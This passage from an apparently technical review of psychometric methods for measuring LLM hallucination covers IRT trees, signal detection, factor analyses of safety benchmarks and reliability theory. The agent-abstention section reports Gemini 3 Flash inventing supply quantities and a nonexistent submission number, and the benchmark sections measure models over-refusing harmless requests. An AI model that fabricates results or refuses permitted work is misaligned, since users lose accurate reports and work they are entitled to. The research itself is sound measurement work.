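- P(right given an answer) = σ(κ − b₂)
- P(wrong) = P(answer) × (1 − P(right given an answer))

A plausible question about an invented treaty might have a low b₁, because models are likely to answer it, and a very high b₂, because their answer cannot be right.

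The analyst fits the tree by splitting each item into two parts. An abstention becomes 0 on the first part and a blank on the second, a wrong answer becomes 1 and 0, and a right answer becomes 1 and 1. General regression software can then estimate both traits and the correlation between them. If that correlation were close to 1 or −1 across many language models, one number would describe each model nearly as well as two. The software that De Boeck and Partchev use cannot estimate discriminations, so their tree amounts to two linked one-parameter models.

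On items with both thresholds at 0, X has ω = 2.20 and κ = 0.85, while Y has ω = −0.20 and κ = −0.41. Changing only b₂ gives these rates of wrong answers:

| Questions | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easier (b₂ = −1) | 12% | 16% |
| Original (b₂ = 0) | 27% | 27% |
| Harder (b₂ = 1) | 48% | 36% |

Y hallucinates more on the easier questions and X on the harder ones. A one-parameter model with a single θ cannot produce this reversal. A ranking by wrong answers can therefore depend on the choice of questions even when the systems' traits are stable, so the "several traits" and "artifact" accounts of hallucination can both be true. The example assumes that both systems answer hard questions as often as easy ones. A system that abstained more on the harder questions would have a smaller increase in errors.

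### Which step comes first

The tree starts with the decision to answer, whereas *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* (Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda, 2018) starts with whether the person knows the answer. In this model, a person who fails to find the answer either guesses or omits the question, and the second trait is the propensity to omit.

The order makes a large difference to OpenAI's SimpleQA results, in which o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini had nearly equal accuracy but very different error rates. These are simple proportions calculated from those results, not fitted traits:

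| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision to answer comes first** | | |
| Answers | 99% | 48% |
| Right when it answers | 24% | 46% |
| **Knowledge comes first** | | |
| Knows the answer | 24% | 22% |
| Answers when it does not know | 99% | 33% |

The newer model looks almost twice as knowledgeable if the decision to answer comes first, but if knowledge comes first, the two models know about the same amount and differ in how often they guess. The knowledge-first calculation treats every correct answer as knowledge, which is reasonable for short free-text questions because lucky guesses are rare. Its last row gives the share of non-correct responses that are errors rather than abstentions. A full statistical model would improve on that rate by adjusting for the difficulty of the questions each language model failed to answer correctly.

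The answer-first and knowledge-first trees both reproduce each model's three counts exactly, so we cannot tell from the counts which is right. The answer-first tree suits a model whose abstentions have little to do with whether it would have answered correctly, while the knowledge-first tree suits one that abstains only on questions it would have answered incorrectly. Education researchers have argued over the same choice for decades.

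### Omitted answers in school tests

Researchers have traditionally either scored an omitted answer as wrong or left it out as missing. Holman and Glas's *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models* introduced a third treatment, which estimates how far the omissions can safely be ignored. The version now commonly used has one trait for ability and another for the tendency to respond, as in the answer-first tree.

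This version relies on an assumption called latent ignorability. Once the two traits are known, whether a person skips a question must not depend on whether that person would have answered it correctly. A more general model, named after the authors of *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996), drops the assumption. It gives the probability of a response as

σ(ξ − β − δx),

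where ξ is the person's tendency to respond, β is the item's threshold, and x is 1 if the person would have been right and 0 otherwise. If δ is 0, latent ignorability holds. If δ is strongly negative, people almost always respond when they would be right, so nearly every omission conceals a wrong answer.

Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, simulated 1,500 people answering 20 items under different values of δ. With 10% of answers missing, the errors in estimated average ability, in standard deviations, were:

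| Treatment of omissions | Skipping unrelated to the would-be result (δ = 0) | Only would-be errors skipped (δ = −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong | −0.139 | About 0 |
| Leave out as missing | +0.037 | +0.159 |
| Model with two traits | About 0 | +0.149 |

Both traditional treatments of omitted answers can bias estimates of ability. Scoring omissions as wrong makes people look less able than they are if they skip questions they could have answered. Leaving omissions out makes people look more able than they are if they skip only questions they would have failed, and the two-trait model barely reduces that error. At intermediate values of δ, both the two-trait model and scoring omissions as wrong gave biased estimates. The Mislevy-Wu model was nearly unbiased except for an error of 0.054 in the most extreme condition, where 30% of answers were missing.

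Robitzsch then analyzed the mathematics answers of 167,092 students from 45 countries in PISA 2018, an international school assessment. In most countries, scoring omissions as wrong fitted the data better than the two-trait model. Whether a student would have answered correctly also had more effect on skipping when a question required a written answer than when it was multiple choice. Most hallucination tests also require written answers. If language models behave like these students, the answer-first tree will overestimate the knowledge of models that tend to decline questions they would get wrong.

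The choice of how to treat missing answers depends on more than model fit. Rose, von Davier and Xu (2010), in *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, compared traditional treatments with model-based ones. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* cites their work as evidence that the choice can change country rankings. According to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, PISA scored all missing answers as incorrect until 2012. Since 2015 it has treated questions that students did not reach as if they had not been on the test, but it still scores skipped questions as incorrect. Some researchers regard the choice as a decision about what the test should reward, which data cannot settle. Robitzsch takes a similar view, arguing that a country could exploit lenient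 scoring by having its students skip questions.

When the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, a cautious model can get a low rate by declining to answer, even if it knew the answers it withheld. A school test that scores omissions as wrong would penalize the same caution.

Researchers can more easily repeat a question to a language model than to a student, forbid abstention and see whether the model would have been right. This would provide direct evidence about δ, as long as the new instruction did not change the answer. Researchers should also separate refusals from responses cut off by a length limit, which resemble questions a student did not reach. *Modeling Skipped and Not‐Reached Items Using IRTrees* extends the tree to distinguish skipped questions from those not reached.

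### Discrimination and criterion

The parameter δ describes how strongly the decision to answer depends on being right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, measures a similar dependence with fewer assumptions about individual items. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains the theory with memory tests, in which people see a mix of old and new faces and say which ones they have seen before. People differ both in how well they remember and in how much evidence they need before saying "old".

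A hallucination test can use the same design with answerable and unanswerable questions. The hit rate H is the share of answerable questions that the model answers, and the false alarm rate F is the share of unanswerable ones that it answers. The theory assumes that each question gives the model some evidence that it can be answered. The strength of this evidence varies between questions but is higher on average for answerable ones. The model answers whenever the strength exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

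Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of question, in standard deviations. It is a property of the model, unlike the discrimination parameter a, which is a property of an item. The criterion's position, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the two averages. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2,

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the model leans toward abstaining, and a negative c means it leans toward answering.

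If a model has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c = 0. For a second model with rates of 0.60 and 0.10, d′ = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 and c = 0.51. The second model answers half as many unanswerable questions, but it is slightly worse at distinguishing them from answerable ones. Its lower false alarm rate comes from its higher criterion. With a criterion high enough to bring its false alarm rate down to 0.10, the first model would still answer about 66% of answerable questions, compared with the second model's 60%.

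A test with only one kind of question, such as questions about invented entities, cannot separate sensitivity (d′) from response bias (c). Wixted says that relying on such a test is a surprisingly common mistake. In a recognition memory test, a person who says "old" to 25 previously seen faces may have an excellent memory or may say "old" to every face.

Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are another difficulty because they make z infinite. A standard correction replaces a false alarm rate of 0 with 0.5/N, where N is the number of unanswerable questions. A model with no false alarms gets a corrected rate of 0.01 on a test with 50 such questions and 0.001 on a test with 500. Its d′ is therefore about 0.76 higher on the longer test, despite the same perfect record. Wixted recommends avoiding extreme rates by improving the test, which for strong language models would mean using harder unanswerable questions.

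The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread for both kinds of question. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, checked this assumption on three small models that answered trivia and other factual questions. The study compared right answers with wrong ones, instead of answerable questions with unanswerable ones. Its measure of evidence was the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. When spreads are unequal, a d′ calculated from one pair of rates changes as the criterion moves, so a model that has only become more cautious can appear to discriminate better or worse.

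Cacioli therefore used a version of d′ that allows unequal spreads. On this measure, Mistral-7B-Instruct separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct (1.97 against 1.39). But the order reversed on AUROC, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions (0.713 against 0.773). Grouping the confidence values differently also cut Mistral's d′ estimates to between 1.45 and 1.59, so the comparison between the two models is unreliable. The scoring program also marked many right answers as wrong, with a missed-match rate of 30.1% in a human check. The criterion is a point on a confidence scale and doesn't record when the models actually abstained.

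### Two reasons to abstain

A model may abstain because it doubts its answer or because the question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether one confidence threshold could handle both cases. Wagner gave five models from three families up to 300 questions each, half of them unanswerable, and compared the models' confidence on questions they answered correctly, answerable questions they got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

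Confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong answers or answers to unanswerable questions, but it barely separated the latter two. It distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54–0.67, while a classifier using the models' internal activations reached 0.97–0.99. Much of the classifier's success came from the wording of the questions, however, since a classifier using only their words reached 0.87.

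Wagner then used real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on false assumptions. The models' confidence in their answers identified these questions little better than chance (0.50–0.58). The classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.69–0.73, compared with 0.59 for wording alone. The models therefore had some internal information about false premises that their confidence did not reflect.

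On Llama-3.1-8B, a policy with separate thresholds for answerability and correctness kept 75% of the correct answers while meeting set limits on both kinds of failure, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. A learned combination of the two signals kept 81%, but it was no longer clear which kind of failure each signal controlled.

These experiments concern hallucination itself, though Wagner added the thresholds rather than relying on the models' own tendency to abstain. They suggest that willingness to answer may not be one trait either. The same model could have a different d′ on questions with false premises than on answerable questions about obscure facts.

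### A propensity with an ideal band

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues turn their idea that a propensity can be too weak or too strong into a formula. They give each item a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and model the probability of success as

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ)).

The first σ term is small when the propensity θ is too weak, and the second is small when it is too strong. The factor A sets the peak, midway between the limits, to 1. The formula also increases the slope for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success close to 50% at the limits. For a band from −1 to 1 and a starting slope of 1, the formula gives a 100% chance of success at θ = 0, 57% at either limit and 7% at −2 or 2. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the formula becomes the 2PL.

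The language model GPT-4.1 sets the limits using a rubric that describes propensity levels from −3 to 3. Starting at the neutral level, 0, it moves down one level at a time and judges whether an agent at that level would still choose the unbiased option more than half the time. The last level that passes becomes the lower limit, and the same procedure going up gives the upper limit. With the limits fixed, the researchers can estimate θ for a single model by maximum likelihood. They don't need answers from a large sample of models, but the estimate depends on GPT-4.1's judgments.

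One item for ultracrepidarianism, the habit of making claims beyond one's knowledge, describes a journalist asking an economist about an experimental biomedical technology. The economist can give a confident analysis, admit a lack of expertise or talk about inflation instead. GPT-4.1 set the band from −3 to 2. Since −3 is the bottom of the scale, only too high a propensity causes failure on this item.

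Twelve models each answered questions under seven system prompts, ranging from extreme prudence to extreme overreach, and with no system prompt. The measured propensity generally followed the prompt, with exceptions. Llama 3.2 stayed slightly below zero even under the strongest instruction to overreach (−0.18), perhaps because it resisted or could not follow the instruction. For GPT-4o, the supposedly neutral prompt raised the score from −0.55 to 0.22, more than half the distance between the highest and lowest models without a system prompt. Scores therefore depend on the prompt, as a policy account of hallucination would predict, and a model's score should be reported with the prompt used.

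Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether annotated bands help predict success on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service examinations. They added the bands for three propensities to ratings of the abilities each question requires. On a benchmark not used to train the predictor, this raised the average AUROC by 0.019, with gains for ten of the twelve models. When training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily be due to chance. Bands also predicted success better than their midpoints alone in most comparisons, so the width of a band adds some predictive information.

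None of these experiments measured a hallucination rate. In the ultracrepidarianism items, a model chooses among described actions, and choosing the overconfident one is different from producing a false statement. The closest test is the set of 360 questions, half of which can't be answered from the supplied text. Answering one of those would be a hallucination, but the researchers predicted overall success, so declining an answerable question also counted as a failure.

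The band model is also hard to apply to factual hallucination because whether a model should answer a question depends on whether it knows the answer. If a model knows who won a particular prize, any level of willingness high enough to produce an answer is fine, but if it does not know, the level should be low enough to produce an abstention. One band for all models cannot represent both cases, so the limits would have to vary with each model's knowledge.

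### What each model would call the trait

| Model | Closest equivalent of a hallucination trait | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-trait IRT | θ, a mixture of ignorance and willingness to answer | Wrong or not wrong, for many models |
| Answer-first tree | Willingness to answer (ω), with knowledge (κ) estimated separately | Right, wrong or abstained, for many models |
| Knowledge-first model | Readiness to guess when the answer is unknown | Right, wrong or abstained, plus the option chosen, for many respondents |
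| Signal detection | A low criterion (c), with discrimination (d′) measured separately | Answerable and unanswerable questions, for as few as one model |
| Ideal band | Position on the ultracrepidarianism scale | Questions with annotated bands, for as few as one model |

The knowledge-first model may need the largest sample. Kreitchmann and colleagues tested theirs on simulated samples of 500 to 2,000 people, and most studies include far fewer language models than that.

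Suppose a developer teaches system Y many new facts without changing how often it answers. Y gives fewer wrong answers, so its estimated tendency to hallucinate falls under the one-trait model. Under the answer-first tree, its estimated knowledge rises and its estimated willingness to answer stays the same. If the developer instead trains Y to decline more often, Y also gives fewer wrong answers, but under the tree its estimated willingness falls. The one-trait model does not distinguish these two changes, although only the first makes Y more useful to someone who needs answers.

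## Studies of many models at once: whether one factor appears

If language models differ in one general tendency to hallucinate, those that do badly on one hallucination test should also do badly on others. Researchers can check for this pattern by applying factor analysis to many models' scores on several tests. They have already used the method to study models' abilities, refusals of harmful requests and answers to personality questionnaires. No one appears to have published a factor or IRT analysis of models' answers to individual questions from several hallucination tests, so the evidence below is mostly indirect.

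### What a factor is

Under a one-factor model, the standardized score of model i on test j is

score = λ_j f_i + u_ij,

where f_i is the model's position on the factor, λ_j is the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on the factor), and u_ij is everything else. Any two tests then correlate at the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would correlate at 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The factor would explain 57% of the variance in their scores, which is the average of the squared loadings.

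Some patterns of correlation need more than one factor. Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.7, and so do C and D, but every other pair correlates at 0.1. Two factors can reproduce these correlations, but one factor cannot, whatever its loadings.

Extra factors always improve the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding them. Parallel analysis generates random data of the same size and keeps only the factors that are larger than their random counterparts. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factors reproduce the correlations than a model in which all tests are unrelated, and 0.95 is the usual threshold. Researchers also use the RMSEA, the measure of misfit that Li and colleagues applied to TruthfulQA, but the three criteria often disagree.

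Factor analysis uses only the differences between models, so if all models invented legal cases equally often, that habit would not affect the correlations. The largest differences in the sample dominate the result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten capability benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. A hallucination rate that counts wrong answers as a share of all questions would probably load on this factor too, so one strong factor across several such rates could be general capability.

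### Factors that come from the test method

Tests can also correlate because they share a method. If the same program grades two tests and gives long answers higher scores, models that write at length will do well on both. The resulting factor is called a method factor.

In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed detecting this by measuring each of several traits with several methods. Tests of the same trait should correlate even if their methods differ, and more strongly than tests of different traits that share a method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to 56 capability and safety benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

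Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly. Capability benchmarks for different concepts often correlated as strongly as those for the same concept. Sometimes benchmarks with a similar task structure or score format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. One score from BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. A benchmark's name is therefore weak evidence of what it measures, and the same is probably true of tests labeled "hallucination" or "truthfulness".

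### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the largest factor study that includes a test of truthfulness. They gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 language models, of which 169 responded to all eight. The factor analysis used the 134 models that also had a valid score on every retained item. They fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight ability estimates, and then factor-analyzed the 134-by-8 table of estimates, allowing the factors to correlate.

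One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The one-factor solution fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32, and none of the solutions had a good RMSEA. The two-factor solution had a CFI of 0.88, below the usual threshold, while the three-factor solution reached 0.97. The main version of parallel analysis also favored three factors, but another version favored two.

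| Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
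| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Text-similarity metric | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling potentially harmful health requests | String matching | Contextual harm |

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Refusal strictness correlated with contextual harm at 0.65 but had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01).

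An average of tests that reward opposite behavior is hard to interpret. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard rose from −0.18 to 0.78. A hallucination index could have the same problem if it averaged a test that rewards abstention with one that rewards answering.

The two-stage method assumes that each benchmark measures one ability. To check this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional IRT models directly to 5,055 items. These models give each language model several trait values and let any item depend on all of them. Adding a second dimension greatly improved the fit to held-out models. A third improved it by about half as much, and a fourth only a little. The BIC was best with two dimensions. The researchers conclude that there are at least two dimensions and that the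 evidence for a third is weaker. When they allowed only one dimension, it mainly reflected refusal strictness, with average loadings of 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard.

Even a single refusal test may measure more than one trait. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, fitted IRT models to 81 language models' answers to 398 HarmBench items and compared how well the IRT models predicted held-out answers, measured by log-loss (lower is better). A 2PL with one dimension scored 0.470. A version with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258.

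Much of that gap came from the formula rather than the number of dimensions. A one-dimensional 3PL model, which adds a floor to each item's pass rate, scored 0.322, closing about 70% of the gap. Extra dimensions can therefore make up for a badly shaped item curve, so a study of hallucination should try several one-dimensional formulas before concluding that there are several traits.

### What the truthfulness factor is worth

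The truthfulness factor is not yet a measure of hallucination. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and TruthfulQA tests whether they repeat popular misconceptions, which are only one source of false answers. None of the eight benchmarks tests recall of obscure facts or whether a summary is faithful to its source.

The factor also rests mainly on one correlation, 0.52, between the two benchmarks that define it. Loadings of 0.72 on both benchmarks would produce that correlation, but so would loadings of 0.60 and 0.87, so it is little evidence of how well TruthfulQA measures the factor. With a third or fourth test of truthfulness, researchers could check whether the same factor accounts for all the correlations.

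Models' abilities on TruthfulQA correlate even more strongly, at −0.56, with their abilities on AHB, a test assigned to another factor. Models that refuse more AHB requests thus tend to score worse on truthfulness. Truthfulness can therefore be related to individual tests of refusal even though the two factors correlate at only 0.01. AHB may also load negatively on the truthfulness factor, or the two tests may share something that three factors do not capture.

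Scoring is another concern. The metric for TruthfulQA, BLEURT-20, estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried the same model services again, the median service's score changed on 25% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items. Random changes largely average out over 817 items, but a consistent bias toward a certain style of answer would not. A model that writes careful, qualified sentences might score well on both benchmarks for that reason alone.

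The three factors also separate the benchmarks by scoring method. Language models score all four benchmarks in the refusal group, string matching scores both in the contextual harm group, and the truthfulness pair uses the two remaining methods. AdvBench's placement is especially suspicious, because it tests refusal of harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but is grouped with the only other benchmark scored by string matching. This pattern suggests a method factor but does not prove one. Scoring method also explains the truthfulness pair less well, because its two benchmarks are scored differently. Rescoring the saved answers with a single method and repeating the analysis would help settle the question.

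Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write in an online summary that they named the factors by looking at the loading patterns and that the names need more validation. Their analysis is good evidence against a single safety trait, and it suggests that strictness about harmful requests is a poor guide to truthfulness. It does not show whether models that repeat misconceptions also invent citations or misreport documents.

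### Eagerness to act and knowing when to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models differ only in how eager they are to act or also in how well they recognize when to abstain. It tested 17 models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files. The test has 263 pairs of tasks, each made up of a sound task and a version with one change that makes it wrong to go ahead. For example, the user may omit the booking code that identifies an email, or ask for a nonstop flight with at least one stop.

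Some failures on these tasks are hallucinations in the ordinary sense. In one task, where the tool for checking emergency supplies was missing, Google's Gemini 3 Flash used no tools, invented quantities of bottled water and medical kits, and reported a submission number that did not exist. Others involve actions, such as canceling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions conflict.

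Liu and colleagues applied signal detection theory, using d′ for how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of task and c for its criterion. They count abstentions as the response, so the sign of c is reversed from earlier, and a positive c means the model leans toward acting. If models differed only in how readily they act, they would all have about the same d′.

The d′ values ranged from 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-4o (95% interval 0.76 to 1.23) to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.81 to 2.38). Unequal spreads of evidence probably don't explain this gap, because the two models have almost the same criterion (0.54 and 0.56). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have similar d′ values (1.78 and 1.73) but very different criteria (0.47 and 0.01).

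The correlation between d′ and c across the 17 models, calculated from the published values, is about −0.01. With so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, but these values are no evidence that one number could replace the two.

The two values also changed separately from one model to the next within a family. Each row below lists them in the order of the models:

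| Family | Models | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 1.46, 1.63, 1.73 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.01 |
| Gemini | 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro | 1.49, 2.06 | 0.85, 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 | 1.39, 1.21, 1.20, 1.37, 1.78 | 0.04, 0.19, 0.12, 0.13, 0.47 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, V4 Pro | 1.27, 1.32 | 0.49, 0.76 |

DeepSeek's newer model is more inclined to act than its predecessor but hardly better at telling the tasks apart. Its criterion changed by 0.27 (interval 0.14 to 0.41). GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4 at telling the tasks apart and is also more inclined to act. The Claude and Gemini sequences are harder to interpret as progress between generations because their models differ in product tier as well as release date, with Haiku and Flash being the smaller, cheaper models in their ranges. The intervals for discrimination (d′) also overlap between Haiku 4.5 and Opus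 4.7.

The values also depend on how the model is run. Liu and colleagues reran Opus 4.7 through a different service and in a different harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 92.2% on tasks where it should abstain, but fell from 76.1% to 69.5% on sound tasks. Changing the harness for GPT-5.5 changed each measure by less than three points.

For hallucination, the study supports keeping discrimination and willingness separate. The same models could have a different d′ on factual questions, because a model that answers from memory has to judge the limits of its own knowledge, whereas an agent can often find the problem by reading the instructions or a tool's output.

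### Two warnings from personality questionnaires

A strong factor can also be consistent across many items without measuring what their wording suggests. The personality study by Meyer and colleagues is a clear case. To separate a trait from a response bias (a leaning toward one end of the scale), they compared each respondent's average answer on regular items with the average on reversed ones. A trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, and a response bias pushes them in the same direction. If the trait and the bias are independent, then

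covariance of the two averages = variance of the bias − variance of the trait.

Across the five personality traits, the correlations between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 language models.

Across 29 questionnaires and behavioral tasks on personality and risk, instruments with a larger share of reversed items tended to get less consistent answers. The correlation was −0.95 among the models and −0.41 among people. On instruments with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of consistency, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 for the models, values that researchers would normally take as strong evidence of a trait.

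The bias was fairly stable within each model, especially across instruments of the same type, and larger or commercial models tended to have less of it. A stable tendency like this can therefore produce high reliability and a strong factor, even when the factor is named for the wrong trait.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found a similarly broad pattern in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and computed principal components, weighted sums of the scores that capture as much variance as possible. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. Although the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, anxiety and conspiracy beliefs, 32 of the 45 scores correlated with the first component at more than 0.5 in absolute value.

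Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component partly as a willingness to claim inner experiences and partly as a tendency to give socially desirable answers. Three raters who did not know the hypothesis scored 289 of the items for inner-life content, social desirability and four other properties. Together these ratings explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were associated with the component. Two closely related models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro, scored 1.42 and −10.34 on the component, and scores across all 50 models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05.

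Some of this component could be the response bias that Meyer and colleagues describe. Plisiecki and colleagues weighted the items by patterns in the models' answers instead of the official scoring keys, so a strong tendency to answer toward one end of the scale could have shaped the weights. This bias cannot explain the whole component, because bias alone would not depend on whether an item concerned inner experience.

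The first component explains 47.1% of the variance, almost the same as the 47% that one factor explained in the safety benchmarks, where a one-factor model fitted badly. The share of variance explained is therefore not enough to determine how many traits there are or what they mean.

### How far the warnings apply to factual questions

Factual questions have an advantage over personality items because their answers can be checked against facts. A model that names the wrong prizewinner is wrong, whatever caused the answer. Free-text questions also have no scale with a high and a low end, so the bias that Meyer and colleagues measured cannot occur in the same form. In multiple-choice tests, a preference for a particular option letter could still have a similar effect.

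Willingness to answer is the closest counterpart to response bias. It raises scores on answerable questions and lowers them on unanswerable ones, whereas better discrimination raises both. The covariance test of Meyer and colleagues can be applied directly if we convert each model's two success rates to z-scores. The z-score for acting when appropriate then equals d′/2 + c, and the z-score for abstaining when appropriate equals d′/2 − c, with c signed as in *AGENTABSTAIN*. Across the 17 agents, the criterion (c) accounts for about 78% of the variation between models by this calculation, and discrimination (d′) accounts for 22%. The criterion's share is close to the 81–90% that Meyer and colleagues attribute to response bias.

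Response bias on a personality test hides the trait being measured, but willingness to answer on a hallucination test is part of what users want to know, because it affects how many false statements they receive. If many hallucination tests yielded a single factor, it might be a real and useful measure of that willingness. It would be misleading only if readers took it as a measure of knowledge, or of how well models recognize the limits of what they know.

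### Evidence from hallucination tests

*HALoGEN* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. It measured hallucination in a range of domains and found that no single domain was highly predictive of how much models hallucinate in the others. This counts against a trait so strong that a test in one domain would be enough to measure it, but does not rule out a weaker common factor. If every domain had a loading of 0.7 on a common factor, any two would correlate at 0.49, and one domain would explain only about 24% of the variance in another. That factor would still account for all the correlations, and an average over many domains would measure it well.

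*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* has item-level data on dozens of models but uses only one test, so it cannot show whether a model's tendency to hallucinate carries over to other tests.

Desai and colleagues tested pairs of benchmarks to see whether one trait was enough to describe each pair. They pooled the items of both benchmarks, hid a fifth of the answers, and predicted the hidden answers with two versions of the 1PL. One version gave each model a single trait value for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate value for each. If separate values predict no better, one trait is enough. The method would suit hallucination tests well, and researchers could apply it to a test of obscure facts and a test of faithful summarization by running the same models on both.

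Each kind of task would need at least two scoring methods, so that the researchers could distinguish correlations caused by a shared scoring method from those caused by a shared trait. They would also have to record abstentions separately and measure each model's knowledge on questions it was not allowed to decline. Otherwise the single trait could be the general capability factor with its sign reversed.

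## Reliability studies: how much of a score belongs to the model

Suppose a model hallucinates on 24 of 80 questions. Its 30% rate depends on the model, the choice of questions, the wording of the prompt, chance in that one run, and who or what graded the answers. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each of these contributes to the variance in scores. Unlike item response models such as the 2PL, it needs no assumption about the shape of item curves.

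### Two coefficients

In the simplest design, every model answers the same items once. The score of one model on one item is then

score = overall mean + model effect + item effect + remainder.

The model effect is the difference between the model's long-run average and the average of all models. The item effect is the corresponding difference for the item. The remainder combines chance with the tendency of particular models to do unusually well or badly on particular items. Separating the two requires more than one answer per item from each model.

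Call the variances of these three effects σ²_m, σ²_i and σ²_r. Averaging over n items divides the last two by n. The reliability of the models' ranking is

G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_r/n),

and the reliability of their absolute scores is

Φ = σ²_m / (σ²_m + (σ²_i + σ²_r)/n).

Item difficulty does not appear in G because a harder set of questions raises every model's rate by the same amount and does not change their ranking. It does appear in Φ because it changes the rate itself. A buyer who wants a model that hallucinates less than 5% of the time could accept a model after an easy set of questions and reject the same model after a hard one.

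G has this advantage only if all models answer the same items. If each model gets its own random set, differences in item difficulty also affect the ranking, and its reliability drops to Φ. The error share of attempts and the error share of non-correct responses carry a similar risk.

Testers can add prompts, repeats and graders to the design in the same way. Anything that shifts all models equally lowers only Φ, while anything that affects models differently lowers both coefficients:

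| Source of variation | Example | Lowers G | Lowers Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | A question that fools nearly every model | No | Yes |
| Model by item | One model is weak on case law | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt wording | One wording draws more guesses from every model | No | Yes |
| Model by prompt | A wording makes only one model more cautious | Yes | Yes |
| Grader strictness | A judge flags too many answers from every model | No | Yes |
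| Model by grader | A judge is lenient toward one developer's models | Yes | Yes |
| Chance between repeats | The same question gets a different answer | Yes | Yes |

A study can measure a source of variation only by varying it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate the writing of language learners, points out that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt and one model generalizes only to that prompt and that model. *AI Cartography* (2026) treats whole benchmarks as the sample, so the error in a ranking includes every tendency of models to do relatively better on one benchmark than on another. A G of 0.8 across items from one test is therefore a much weaker result than a G of 0.8 across several tests.

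### Coefficients for hallucination

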